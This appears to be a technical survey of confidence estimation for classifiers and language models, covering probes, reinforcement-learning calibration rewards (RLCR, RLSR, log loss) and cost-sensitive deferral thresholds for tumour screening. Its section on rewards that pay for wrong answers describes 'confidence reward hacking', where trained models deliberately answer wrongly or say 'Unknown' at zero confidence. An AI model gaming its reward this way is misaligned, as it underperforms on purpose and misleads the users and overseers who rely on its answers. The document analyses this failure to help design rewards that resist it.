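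Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested transfer on a binary task. They asked two language models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a program was correct, then tried to predict when this verdict was wrong. In one method, they looked for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict by copying a candidate part from one program's state into another's and checking whether the verdict changed to match. A probe then used only that part.

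For Qwen3-Coder-30B, this probe's failure AUROC was 0.11 higher than the verdict probability's on familiar data, and 0.09 higher when the programming language changed. After the change, it also beat the best ordinary method by an average of 0.04. No method stood out for the other model, gpt-oss-20b. When Campos and colleagues trained on one collection of programming problems and tested on another, no method predicted wrong verdicts reliably.

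Predictions of whether the program itself was correct transferred better between collections, largely because the probes detected problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking different solutions to the same problem. Eusebi and colleagues also fitted a separate probe for each model and task. When tested on a task left out of training, the probe beat the class probability in only some cases.

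A hospital should therefore test a probe on its own labelled scans, separately for each important kind of error, before replacing the class probability with it. Combining the two is safer if the probe has a small weight. In 385 comparisons, with five networks each tested on 77 sets of altered or unusual images, CANARY's failure AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below that of softmax confidence. CANARY avoided larger losses by relying mostly on the softmax, which also limited how much the extra signal could help.

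## Can language models be trained to put less confidence in their wrong answers?

A probe needs access to a model's internal state, which most users of a commercial language model don't have. For them, the model has to state its confidence in its text output. Without special training, models do this badly. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, asked Llama-3-8B to rate its answers to trivia questions from 0 to 10. Most ratings were 8 or higher, although 37% of the answers were wrong, and failure AUROC was only 0.59.

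Developers can improve these numbers with *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. Each response contains some reasoning, an answer and a confidence *c*, and its score, or *reward*, depends on *c* and on whether the answer is right. The training data must therefore include the correct answer to each question, but not a correct confidence. Many of these methods use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for the same question.

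### Four rewards

Standard training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A lucky guess gets the same reward at 100% confidence as at 10%, so the reward does not constrain what confidence the model states.

*Rewarding Doubt* scores the model's confidence with log loss. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier penalty to the correctness reward, a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Luo and colleagues' method, RLSR (reinforcement learning for selection reward), rewards the ranking.

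| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 |
| Log loss (*Rewarding Doubt*) | ln c | ln(1 − c) |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² |
| Rank weight (RLSR) | +α | −α |

At a confidence of 0.9, for example, RLCR gives a reward of 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. In RLSR, α is the response's weight in the weighted form of AURC. This weight is largest for the most confident response and close to zero for the least confident.

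### Training the confidence alone

Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the reward to train only the model's confidence. The model writes its answer first, and the program treats that answer as fixed when the model states its confidence, *c*. The reward is based on log loss, a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is highest when *c* equals the chance that the answer is right. The program keeps *c* slightly away from 0 and 1 because the log of zero would make the reward infinite.

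Llama-3-8B was trained on trivia questions and then tested on two other datasets without further training. Each cell lists failure AUROC, then ECE, and the middle column shows results for a probe of the model's internal state.

| Questions | Untrained model | Probe | *Rewarding Doubt* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia, used in training) | 0.586 / 0.346 | 0.817 / 0.019 | 0.859 / 0.023 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.543 / 0.282 | 0.537 / 0.482 | 0.639 / 0.293 |
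| MedQA (medical examinations) | 0.508 / 0.448 | 0.551 / 0.210 | 0.665 / 0.115 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1%, as intended. After training, the model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones well on familiar questions, and better than the probe did. On MedQA, AUROC rose a little over half as much (0.157 compared with 0.273) from a near-random start, so the ordering was still only moderately good. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose by about 0.10 while ECE hardly changed, which shows that ordering can improve with little change in calibration.

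*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the same log reward in a program that orders medical tests until it can choose among four abdominal diseases. Training alternates between teaching the diagnosis from correct labels and teaching the confidence by reinforcement learning. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the log reward to long answers, where the model writes a confidence score after every sentence. This reward can change the sentences as well as the confidence scores, so *LoVeC* also rewards informativeness and format.

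### Training the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues want a single round of training to improve both. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states c = q, the expected RLCR reward is

$$q-q(1-q)=q^2$$

If q is the probability that the answer is right, stating a confidence c other than q lowers the expected reward by (c − q)². When c = q, the expected reward is q², which rises with q, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

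They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. The last column averages results on six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and everyday reasoning.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Failure AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Failure AUROC, other datasets |
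|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same model, probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

After correctness-only training, the model's written confidence contained no information about which answers were wrong. Its word probabilities were poorly calibrated but ranked errors better than any other signal on HotpotQA, so they contained information that the written confidence lacked. RLCR recovered most of that information in the written confidence and had a clear lead on unfamiliar questions.

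Changing the training reward improves calibration more than changing the prompt. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty before giving a number, ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

RLCR did less well in mathematics. Its failure AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a separate classifier that reads the question and the solution. RLCR also reached 0.78 when the model was first trained on 500 examples of careful uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model, but accuracy on other kinds of questions then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

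### Rewarding the ranking

Luo and colleagues object that RLCR trains models for calibration, while a system that defers doubtful cases needs confidence scores that rank its answers well. AURC measures this ranking, but as a reward it penalizes errors according to their confidence and gives every right answer zero. RLSR gives right answers +α instead. The average reward over a batch is then 1 − 2 × AURC, so the ranking with the lowest AURC still earns the highest average reward.

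AURC also requires ranking the whole dataset, which would be far too slow at every training step. RLSR instead ranks a pool of 1,536 responses, 32 for each of 48 questions. The most confident response in the pool gains or loses 7.91, one in the middle 0.69, and the least confident less than 0.001. If all 32 responses to a question are right, they earn the same reward under correctness-only training, so the model learns nothing from them. RLSR still gives higher rewards to the more confident ones.

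The main experiment again used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA. The first three columns of results cover the original and modified questions, and the last covers the six other datasets that Damani and colleagues used.

| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy on the most confident 10% | AURC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 |
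| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 |

RLSR had the best ranking and RLCR had by far the best calibration. The trained models had similar accuracy over all questions, so most of RLSR's lead in AURC must come from its ranking. The lead was much smaller with training on mathematics problems, where the AURC was 0.24 against 0.26.

To see where the gain came from, Luo and colleagues took the HotpotQA questions that all three trained models got right, or all three got wrong, and compared average confidence:

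| Average confidence | Correctness only | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

The gap depends on the scale of the confidences, so it doesn't measure ordering. Classifier B, for example, has a perfect order but a gap of only 0.01. The AURC figures are better evidence of ordering. The RLCR column is still informative because it resembles classifier A. The model seems to have become well calibrated largely by giving most answers a confidence near its average accuracy.

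RLSR may have beaten an unusually weak run of RLCR. In Luo and colleagues' run of RLCR, accuracy on the six other datasets was 55.3% for the more confident half of answers and 53.5% for the most confident tenth, so the confidence hardly ranked errors at all. Damani and colleagues, who invented RLCR, trained the same model on the same kind of questions and found an average failure AUROC of 0.68 on those six datasets. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, also trained models with the RLCR reward, on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic. They got AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.80 on similar questions, compared with 0.51 and 0.59 after correctness-only training.

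RLSR's advantage on unfamiliar questions also depended on pool size. With 32 questions per pool instead of 48, AURC on the other datasets rose from 0.41 to 0.47, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.46. Luo and colleagues traced the increase to the two mathematics datasets.

### The MedQA test

Luo and colleagues then simulated a medical system that must be right on 75% of the questions it answers. They used the models trained on HotpotQA, which answered 57% to 59% of MedQA questions correctly overall. For each model, they chose a confidence threshold using 1,272 validation questions and applied it to 1,273 new ones.

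| | Correctness only | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | none reaches 75% | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Share of validation questions answered | – | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy on those answers | – | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| Share of test questions answered | – | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Accuracy on those answers | – | 72.2% | 78.9% |

Only RLSR met the 75% target on the test questions, where it got 30 right out of about 38 (3.0% of 1,273). RLCR got 13 right out of about 18 (1.4%), and one more right answer would have put it at 77.8%, above the target. The 95% confidence intervals are about 64% to 89% for RLSR and 49% to 88% for RLCR, so we can't tell from this test which method is better. Both intervals include 75%, so we also can't conclude that either method meets the target.

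The result for correctness-only training is firmer. That model was right on only 66.6% of the validation questions it answered with the maximum confidence of 1.0, and no confidence threshold can be stricter than 1.0. Temperature scaling didn't help, because it doesn't change the order of the confidence scores.

RLSR's threshold is also at the top of its scale, so the hospital could not make it stricter if it later found too many errors among the accepted answers. With either method, doctors would still have to answer at least 97% of the questions themselves.

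### Ranking attempts at the same question

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) applies a ranking penalty within each question instead of across a batch. The model makes eight attempts at each question about an image, and the simple margin penalty for classifiers applies to every pair of one right and one wrong attempt. The right attempt's confidence needs to be only 0.05 higher than the wrong one's to avoid the penalty. The program averages the penalty over the pairs and deducts it from the rewards of the attempts involved. A second penalty requires lower confidence on a damaged copy of the image than on the original, with a larger drop for heavier damage.

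Comparing attempts at the same question keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the training signal, but a hospital queue ranks different patients. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to a right attempt and 0.50 to a wrong one on an easy scan, and 0.95 and 0.90 on a hard scan. Both gaps are at least 0.05, so the penalty is zero, yet the wrong answer on the hard scan has higher confidence than the right answer on the easy one. The penalty also has no effect on errors the model makes consistently, because if all eight attempts at a question are wrong, there are no pairs of right and wrong attempts to compare.

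The results are averages over six sets of multiple-choice questions, with clean and damaged images. Each cell gives accuracy first and ECE second.

| Model | Correctness only | With ranking penalty | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 43.8% / 0.359 | 55.7% / 0.336 | 54.4% / 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% / 0.329 | 54.4% / 0.340 | 58.0% / 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6% / 0.330 | 65.6% / 0.340 | 63.4% / 0.284 |

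The ranking penalty mainly made the models more accurate, and ECE rose slightly on two of the three. Cui and colleagues suggest that learning to rank attempts also strengthens the reasoning behind correct ones. They evaluate accuracy, ECE and the Brier score, none of which isolates how well confidence ranks the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty improved that ranking, which was its direct aim.

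### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, disagree with Luo and colleagues. They point out that RLSR's reward isn't proper, so it doesn't guarantee calibration. They are more concerned that a badly designed reward can give a model a higher reward for deliberately answering wrongly.

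The Brier penalty without a correctness reward is the simplest example. If the model gives an answer with a 40% chance of being right and honestly states 40% confidence, it scores −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24 on average. If it gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it scores 0, because it has correctly stated that the answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids it by holding the answer fixed while training the confidence.

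Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a scheme that can't be gamed in this way:

- f rises with confidence and g falls.
- The expected reward is highest when *c* equals *q*, the chance of being right.
- The best expected reward rises with *q*, so the model always gains from a better answer.

They prove that a scheme meets all three if

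$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}<0\quad\text{for all } c,\qquad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

where f(0) and g(0) are the limits as confidence approaches zero. The equation makes the reward proper. The last inequality deals with deliberate errors. When c = q, the best expected reward rises with *q* at a rate of f(c) − g(c), and this difference grows with confidence. If it isn't negative at zero, it isn't negative anywhere. Correctness-only reward meets a weaker version of the conditions, in which the two fractions may be zero. It never pays for a wrong answer, but it doesn't train the confidence either.

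Now give the Brier penalty a weight *k*, so that f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc². Both fractions equal −2k, so the reward is proper for any positive weight. At zero confidence a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the last condition holds only if *k* is at most 1. The best expected reward is q(1 − k + kq):

| Weight k | Right answer at zero confidence | Honest answer with q = 0.3 | Deliberate error at zero confidence |
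|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.195 | 0 |
| 1 (RLCR) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.12 | 0 |

With a weight *k* above 1, a model gets a higher expected reward from a deliberate error whenever its chance *q* of answering correctly is below 1 − 1/*k*. At *k* = 2, that covers every question the model has less than an even chance of answering correctly. A weight below 1 also avoids rewarding deliberate errors, but it shrinks the penalty for misstating confidence, which is *k*(*c* − *q*)², where *c* is the stated confidence. RLCR uses a weight of 1, the largest that doesn't reward deliberate errors.

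Log loss always leaves some cases where a deliberate error earns a higher expected reward than the model's best answer, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Damani and colleagues had already proved this. When log loss has a weight of 1 beside the correctness reward, these cases occur where *q*, the probability that the best answer is right, is below about 0.65. With a weight of 0.19, they occur only below about 0.013, which hardly matters in practice.

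### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards. On a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log loss, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
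| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, accuracy fell by a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, so the questions the model stopped answering were mostly ones it was likely to get wrong. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Log loss with a weight of 0.19 did no visible harm.

The incentive doesn't always reduce accuracy. With k = 2, accuracy barely changed on one mathematics dataset, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time, but it fell to practically zero on another. Tan and colleagues don't establish when hacking appears.

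A reward scheme that meets the conditions can still train a model badly. Another reward tested gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, which penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. A hospital might want this asymmetry, and across the experiments rewards of this kind tended to make models less overconfident. But on the second mathematics dataset, accuracy on easy problems was 33% with this reward, compared with 53% with a reward for correctness only. At low confidence, it gives about half as much reward as RLCR for a right answer, which may be too little for the model to learn from.

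Yang and colleagues found the same danger in a separate comparison. Llama-3.2-3B answered 37.2% of test questions correctly before training, 43.3% after RLCR and 13.1% after training with the Brier penalty alone. The Brier-only model had the lowest ECE of the three, at 0.060. Deliberate errors with zero confidence are perfectly calibrated and ranked, so the problem shows up in AUGRC, which includes accuracy, but not in ECE or failure AUROC. The identity that links the measures gives an AUGRC of about 0.41 for the Brier-only model and 0.21 for RLCR.

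### Is the ranking reward open to the same objection?

Tan and colleagues' conditions assume that the reward depends only on the response's own confidence, whereas RLSR's reward depends on the whole pool. But if the other responses stay fixed, a higher confidence c gives the response a higher rank and a larger weight A(c), so f(c) = A(c) and g(c) = −A(c).

RLSR meets the condition that guards against deliberate errors, because its weight is never negative and so a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at any confidence. The published results are consistent with this, since accuracy over all questions didn't collapse. But a right answer earns only 2A(c) more than a wrong one, which is close to zero at the bottom of the ranking, so the model has little incentive to answer correctly there. RLCR has the same weakness, because its difference is 2c, which is also close to zero when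 confidence is low.

RLSR fails the condition for a proper reward, and the failure goes beyond calibration. The expected reward of a single response is

$$A(c)\,(2q-1)$$

If *q*, the chance that the answer is right, is above one half, the expected reward rises with confidence and is highest at maximum confidence, while if *q* is below one half, it is highest at minimum confidence. An answer with a 55% chance of being right and one with a 95% chance would therefore both earn the most at maximum confidence.

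This can be true even though the pool's average reward is highest when the answers are in the right order, as a pool of two answers shows. Their chances of being right are 0.9 and 0.6, and the weights are 1.5 for the more confident answer and 0.5 for the less confident one.

| More confident answer | Expected reward of the 0.9 answer | Expected reward of the 0.6 answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
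| The 0.9 answer | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| The 0.6 answer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The correct order has the higher total reward, but the weaker answer triples its own reward by moving to the top, which lowers the other answer's reward. RLSR credits each response only with its own reward, so training pushes the weaker answer upwards. The push scales with 2q − 1, which is 0.2 for the weaker answer and 0.8 for the stronger one. Stronger answers should therefore rise first, and a useful order can appear during training even though the reward pushes both answers towards the same end point. How long this order would survive further training is unknown.

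The two rewards also correspond to different assumptions about the user. Suppose a hospital picks a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1 and accepts an answer if its confidence is above *t*. An accepted answer earns 2(1 − t) if it is right and loses 2t if it is wrong. The average over all thresholds is exactly the RLCR reward. When *t* is high, errors are penalized heavily, so a model does best to report a confidence below *t* for an answer with a 55% chance of being right. RLSR averages over coverages instead, and at each coverage a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses. Accepting the same answer therefore has a positive expected reward, however strict the hospital is.

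Calibration training may leave the ordering poor, as Luo and colleagues point out and as happened in their own RLCR run. Tan and colleagues are right that a ranking reward doesn't produce usable probabilities, but a developer with labelled cases can often correct those afterwards. The damage from an incentive to overstate confidence in doubtful answers is harder to repair, because answers tied at the highest confidence have lost their order.

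### Yes-or-no decisions

The experiments mostly used questions with many possible answers, and the incentives are different for a binary decision. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a tumour being present, it can answer "tumour" with a confidence of 0.8 or "no tumour" with a confidence of 0.2. Both answers have the same expected Brier penalty, so a reward based only on the Brier score does not favour the more probable class. Adding any reward for correctness does. The model could deliberately give an answer that is certain to be wrong only by using a third response, such as "unknown", and a developer can prevent this by accepting only the two valid answers.

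RLSR is less suited to binary decisions. A sensible model always picks the more probable class, so *q* is never below one half, and the reward would favor higher confidence on every response. On HotpotQA, many answers were more likely wrong than right, and the reward lowered the model's confidence in those. RLSR's lead over RLCR was much smaller on the mathematics problems, where the trained models were right about 73% of the time. That fits this account, but other explanations are possible.

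Luo and colleagues didn't test a purely binary task. Until someone does, a proper reward with a correctness term is the safer starting point for a tumour classifier, provided the developer checks failure AUROC and accuracy as well as ECE. These checks don't show whether the model acts on the confidence it states.

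## What changes when a missed danger costs more than a false alarm?

The training methods described so far penalize a missed tumour and a false alarm equally, but a missed tumour may lead to a patient's death, while a false alarm may lead only to a second scan. When one error does more harm than the other, the hospital needs a separate confidence threshold for each kind of decision, and a queue sorted by confidence can put the wrong cases first.

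### From one threshold to two

One threshold is enough when both errors cost the same. Suppose an error costs 1, a review costs *d*, and a right decision costs nothing. Accepting a decision with a chance *q* of being right has an expected cost of 1 − *q*, so the hospital should accept it if 1 − *q* is less than *d* and defer it otherwise. This is *Chow's rule*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the binary version in terms of the tumour probability *p*:

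$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{tumour} & p>1-d\\ \text{defer} & d\le p\le 1-d\\ \text{no tumour} & p<d\end{cases}$$

With d = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8, and both correspond to a confidence of 0.8. The rule depends only on which side of a threshold *p* falls, so it treats 0.88 and 0.96 alike.

Now let a miss cost *M*, a false alarm *F* and a review *R*. The expected cost is pM for "no tumour", (1 − p)F for "tumour", and *R* for a review. Comparing each decision with a review gives two thresholds:

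$$\text{no tumour if } p<\frac{R}{M},\qquad \text{tumour if } p>1-\frac{R}{F},\qquad \text{defer in between}$$

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) derives a two-threshold rule of this kind for general costs. If the first threshold isn't below the second, reviews aren't worth their cost.

Suppose a miss costs 50, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5. The thresholds for p, the probability of a tumour, are then 0.01 and 0.5, so the hospital should accept a "tumour" decision when its confidence is above 50% but a "no tumour" decision only above 99%. A "no tumour" decision with p = 0.03 has a confidence of 97%, but accepting it costs 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 on average, three times as much as a review, so the hospital should defer it. Accepting a "tumour" decision with a confidence of 60% costs 0.4 on average, less than a review, so the hospital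 should accept it.

These thresholds assume that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the radiologist misses 10% of the tumours sent for review but never raises a false alarm. A review then costs 0.5 + 5*p*, because those misses also cost 50 each. The hospital should now defer only when *p* is between 0.011 and 0.083. Above that range, it should call every scan a tumour, because the expected cost of a false alarm is lower than that of a review that might miss the tumour.

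### A queue in the wrong order

Suppose a network's probabilities are exactly right for 1,000 scans, and it always picks the more probable class. The costs are the same as before, and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| Scans | Tumour probability | Decision | Confidence | Average cost if accepted | Cost if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.002 | No tumour | 0.998 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 0.03 | No tumour | 0.97 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
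| 50 | 0.60 | Tumour | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The network makes about 26 errors, 20 of which are false alarms in the last group. Its failure AUROC is 0.93, and no other score based on the same information could do better. But the six or so misses account for 305 of the total cost of 325.

If the hospital can review only 50 decisions and chooses the least confident ones, it reviews the 50 "tumour" decisions. The total cost rises to 330 because each of those reviews costs more than it saves. Reviewing 50 of the scans with a probability of 0.03 instead lowers the total to 275. The two-threshold rule reviews all 150 of those scans and lowers it to 175.

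So a hospital that reviews decisions in order of their chance of error may not review the most dangerous ones first, even if that order is perfect. It can still use a single queue if it sorts by expected harm. If a missed tumour is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm and *p* is the probability of a tumour, the expected harm is 50*p* for a "no tumour" decision and 1 − *p* for a "tumour" decision. A hospital short of reviewers should also lower its threshold for deciding "tumour", because without a review that decision has the lower expected harm whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 0.02.

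### Why the order isn't enough

Expected costs are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that, for a single error cost, a constant bias in the stated probability raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more. When the threshold is 0.01, even a small bias matters. Suppose a network outputs 0.005 for scans whose true probability is 0.02. These scans fall below the threshold and are accepted, at an average cost of 1 each, twice the cost of a review. Yet if they make up a tenth of all scans, they add only 0.0015 to ECE.

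*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports an earlier finding by Fumera and colleagues that Chow's rule does poorly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors. They instead set a separate threshold for each class. A hospital with enough labelled scans can try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair with the lowest total loss. The probabilities must order cases well within the "tumour" decisions and within the "no tumour" decisions but, as with a single threshold, they don't need to be calibrated.

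Many hospitals would struggle to say that a miss is exactly 50 times as bad as a false alarm. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids the need for this ratio by limiting the share of deferred cases in each class. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) limits the error rate in each class instead. A hospital might allow 1% of tumours to be missed and 10% of healthy patients to be called back, then look for the rule that defers the fewest scans within those limits. The 2026 paper proves bounds on how well a rule learned from a limited sample can do this.

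### Separate measures for each decision

When tumours are rare, a good overall failure AUROC can hide a poor ordering of misses. The measure averages over errors, so each kind of error counts in proportion to its number. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a tumour, and a network misses 20 of them and raises 300 false alarms. A random right decision has higher confidence than a random false alarm 95% of the time, but higher confidence than a random miss only 40% of the time. Overall,

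$$\mathrm{AUROC}_f=\frac{300\times0.95+20\times0.40}{320}=0.92$$

The misses rank worse than chance, but they make up only a sixteenth of the errors. To detect this, the hospital can calculate failure AUROC separately for "no tumour" decisions, whose only errors are misses, and for "tumour" decisions, whose only errors are false alarms. It should group the scans by the network's decision because it doesn't know a new patient's true class. With 20 misses, the figure for "no tumour" decisions will be imprecise, but the overall figure barely reflects how the misses rank.

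Some evidence from medicine suggests that poor calibration on positive cases matters. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested MedFuse, a model that combines several kinds of patient data, on 25 clinical conditions. For some conditions, calibration was poor among the rarer positive cases. Rejecting low-confidence predictions didn't help for those conditions, and ordinary AUROC on the remaining cases stayed near chance. Across conditions and training runs, worse calibration of the positive class was associated with smaller gains from rejection. This is only a correlation, and both problems could arise because a condition is hard to recognize.

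A developer can also separate the two decisions during training. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama, 2020) presents a method that looks for the largest set of cases a model can label "tumour" with few false alarms, and the largest set it can label "no tumour" with few misses. In the paper's tests, this method decided more cases at low error rates than the best existing methods.

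### Putting costs into measures and losses

AURC and AUGRC can include the costs if each miss counts as 50 and each false alarm as 1. For the 1,000 scans above, this reverses the comparison between the two queues:

| Queue sorted by | AUGRC, all errors equal | AUGRC with costs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.0020 | 0.077 |
| Expected cost | 0.0048 | 0.068 |

Traub and colleagues warn that error values other than 0 and 1 may amplify AURC's emphasis on confident errors. If the most confident of 1,000 decisions were a miss, it would add 0.37 to cost-weighted AURC but only 0.05 to cost-weighted AUGRC.

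*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) assigned each case its own cost and measured cost-weighted error on five datasets at different coverages, meaning the share of cases the model accepts. Deferring the cases the model was least confident about generally lowered the cost-weighted error on the rest. Weighting the training loss by these costs gave mixed results. On the Turkey dataset, it raised the error when the model accepted fewer than about half of the cases and lowered it when the model accepted more than about 70%. On iNaturalist, it raised the error at every coverage.

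In theory, a weighted loss changes confidence in a useful way. If each tumour case counts 50 times as much in cross-entropy, the ideal output changes from *p* to 50p/(50p + 1 − p). A scan with p = 0.03 gets 0.61, so the network calls it a tumour with low confidence, and the scan goes to the front of the queue. A scan with p = 0.60 gets 0.99. A developer can make the same change after training by adding ln 50, about 3.9, to every logit, which avoids the risk that training with the weighted loss produces a worse network.

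A ranking loss can also include the costs, by multiplying a pair's penalty by 50 if the wrong decision is a miss. For a "no tumour" decision with p = 0.03 and a "tumour" decision with p = 0.60, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.97 × 0.40 = 0.388, and the chance of the reverse is 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.018. An unweighted loss pushes the "no tumour" decision higher in the ranking. With the weight, the reverse case counts as 0.9, so the loss pushes the "tumour" decision higher, as the costs require. This calculation shows the direction of the push, but not how well a trained network would rank new cases. The same factor can be used when AURC is the training loss, because the formula that Zhou and colleagues use has a general loss term.

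### The Fragility Index

Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, propose a measure that gives more weight to severe misrankings. For a healthy patient and a tumour patient, the *ranking error* ε is the healthy patient's tumour probability minus the tumour patient's. It is positive if the network ranks the pair wrongly. The *Fragility Index* measures how quickly the average ranking error could grow if future patients differed from those in the sample. In its main version, with a target of zero, it is the smallest positive *k* for which

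$$k\,\ln\Bigl(\text{average of } e^{\varepsilon/k}\text{ over all pairs}\Bigr)\le 0$$

The exponential makes the largest ranking errors dominate the average. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with two networks and four patients:

| | Probabilities for tumour patients | Probabilities for healthy patients | Accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | Fragility Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.073 |
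| Second network | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.163 |

Both networks raise one false alarm, but the second does so with more confidence. The share of pairs with a ranking error of θ or more can't exceed e^(−θ/FI), where FI is the index. For θ = 0.2, this limit is 6% for the first network and 29% for the second.

The index compares every tumour patient with every healthy one, so a large majority of healthy patients doesn't hide errors on the rare tumours. But it gives misses and false alarms the same weight. A tumour patient at 0.1 and a healthy patient at 0.3 have a ranking error of 0.2, with the tumour missed at 90% confidence. A tumour patient at 0.7 and a healthy patient at 0.9 have the same ranking error, although the mistake here is a false alarm at 90% confidence. The index also depends on the scale of the probabilities. Halving all of them halves the index without changing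 the order of any pair, so a low value may only mean that the network's probabilities are close together.

Cui and colleagues tested training methods based on the index with records of 918 patients, 55% of whom had heart disease. To simulate unreliable data, they flipped 20% of the training labels. In a simulated clinic, a review cost 1, a false alarm cost 4, 8 or 12, and a miss cost 2 to 10 times as much as a false alarm. Training aimed to reduce confident errors of both kinds. To account for the unequal costs, they chose two thresholds for each network using validation cases, then measured the cost on other cases. The two fragility-based methods had lower average costs than ordinary training at every cost setting, and one of them had the lowest average cost of five methods at almost every cost ratio. The networks sent 28% to 43% of patients for review when a false alarm cost 4, and 60%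 to 71% when it cost 12.

### A robot that executes, asks or refuses

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies expected costs to robots that take instructions through a language model. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask a question or refuse. Derner assigns a loss to each combination:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
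| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

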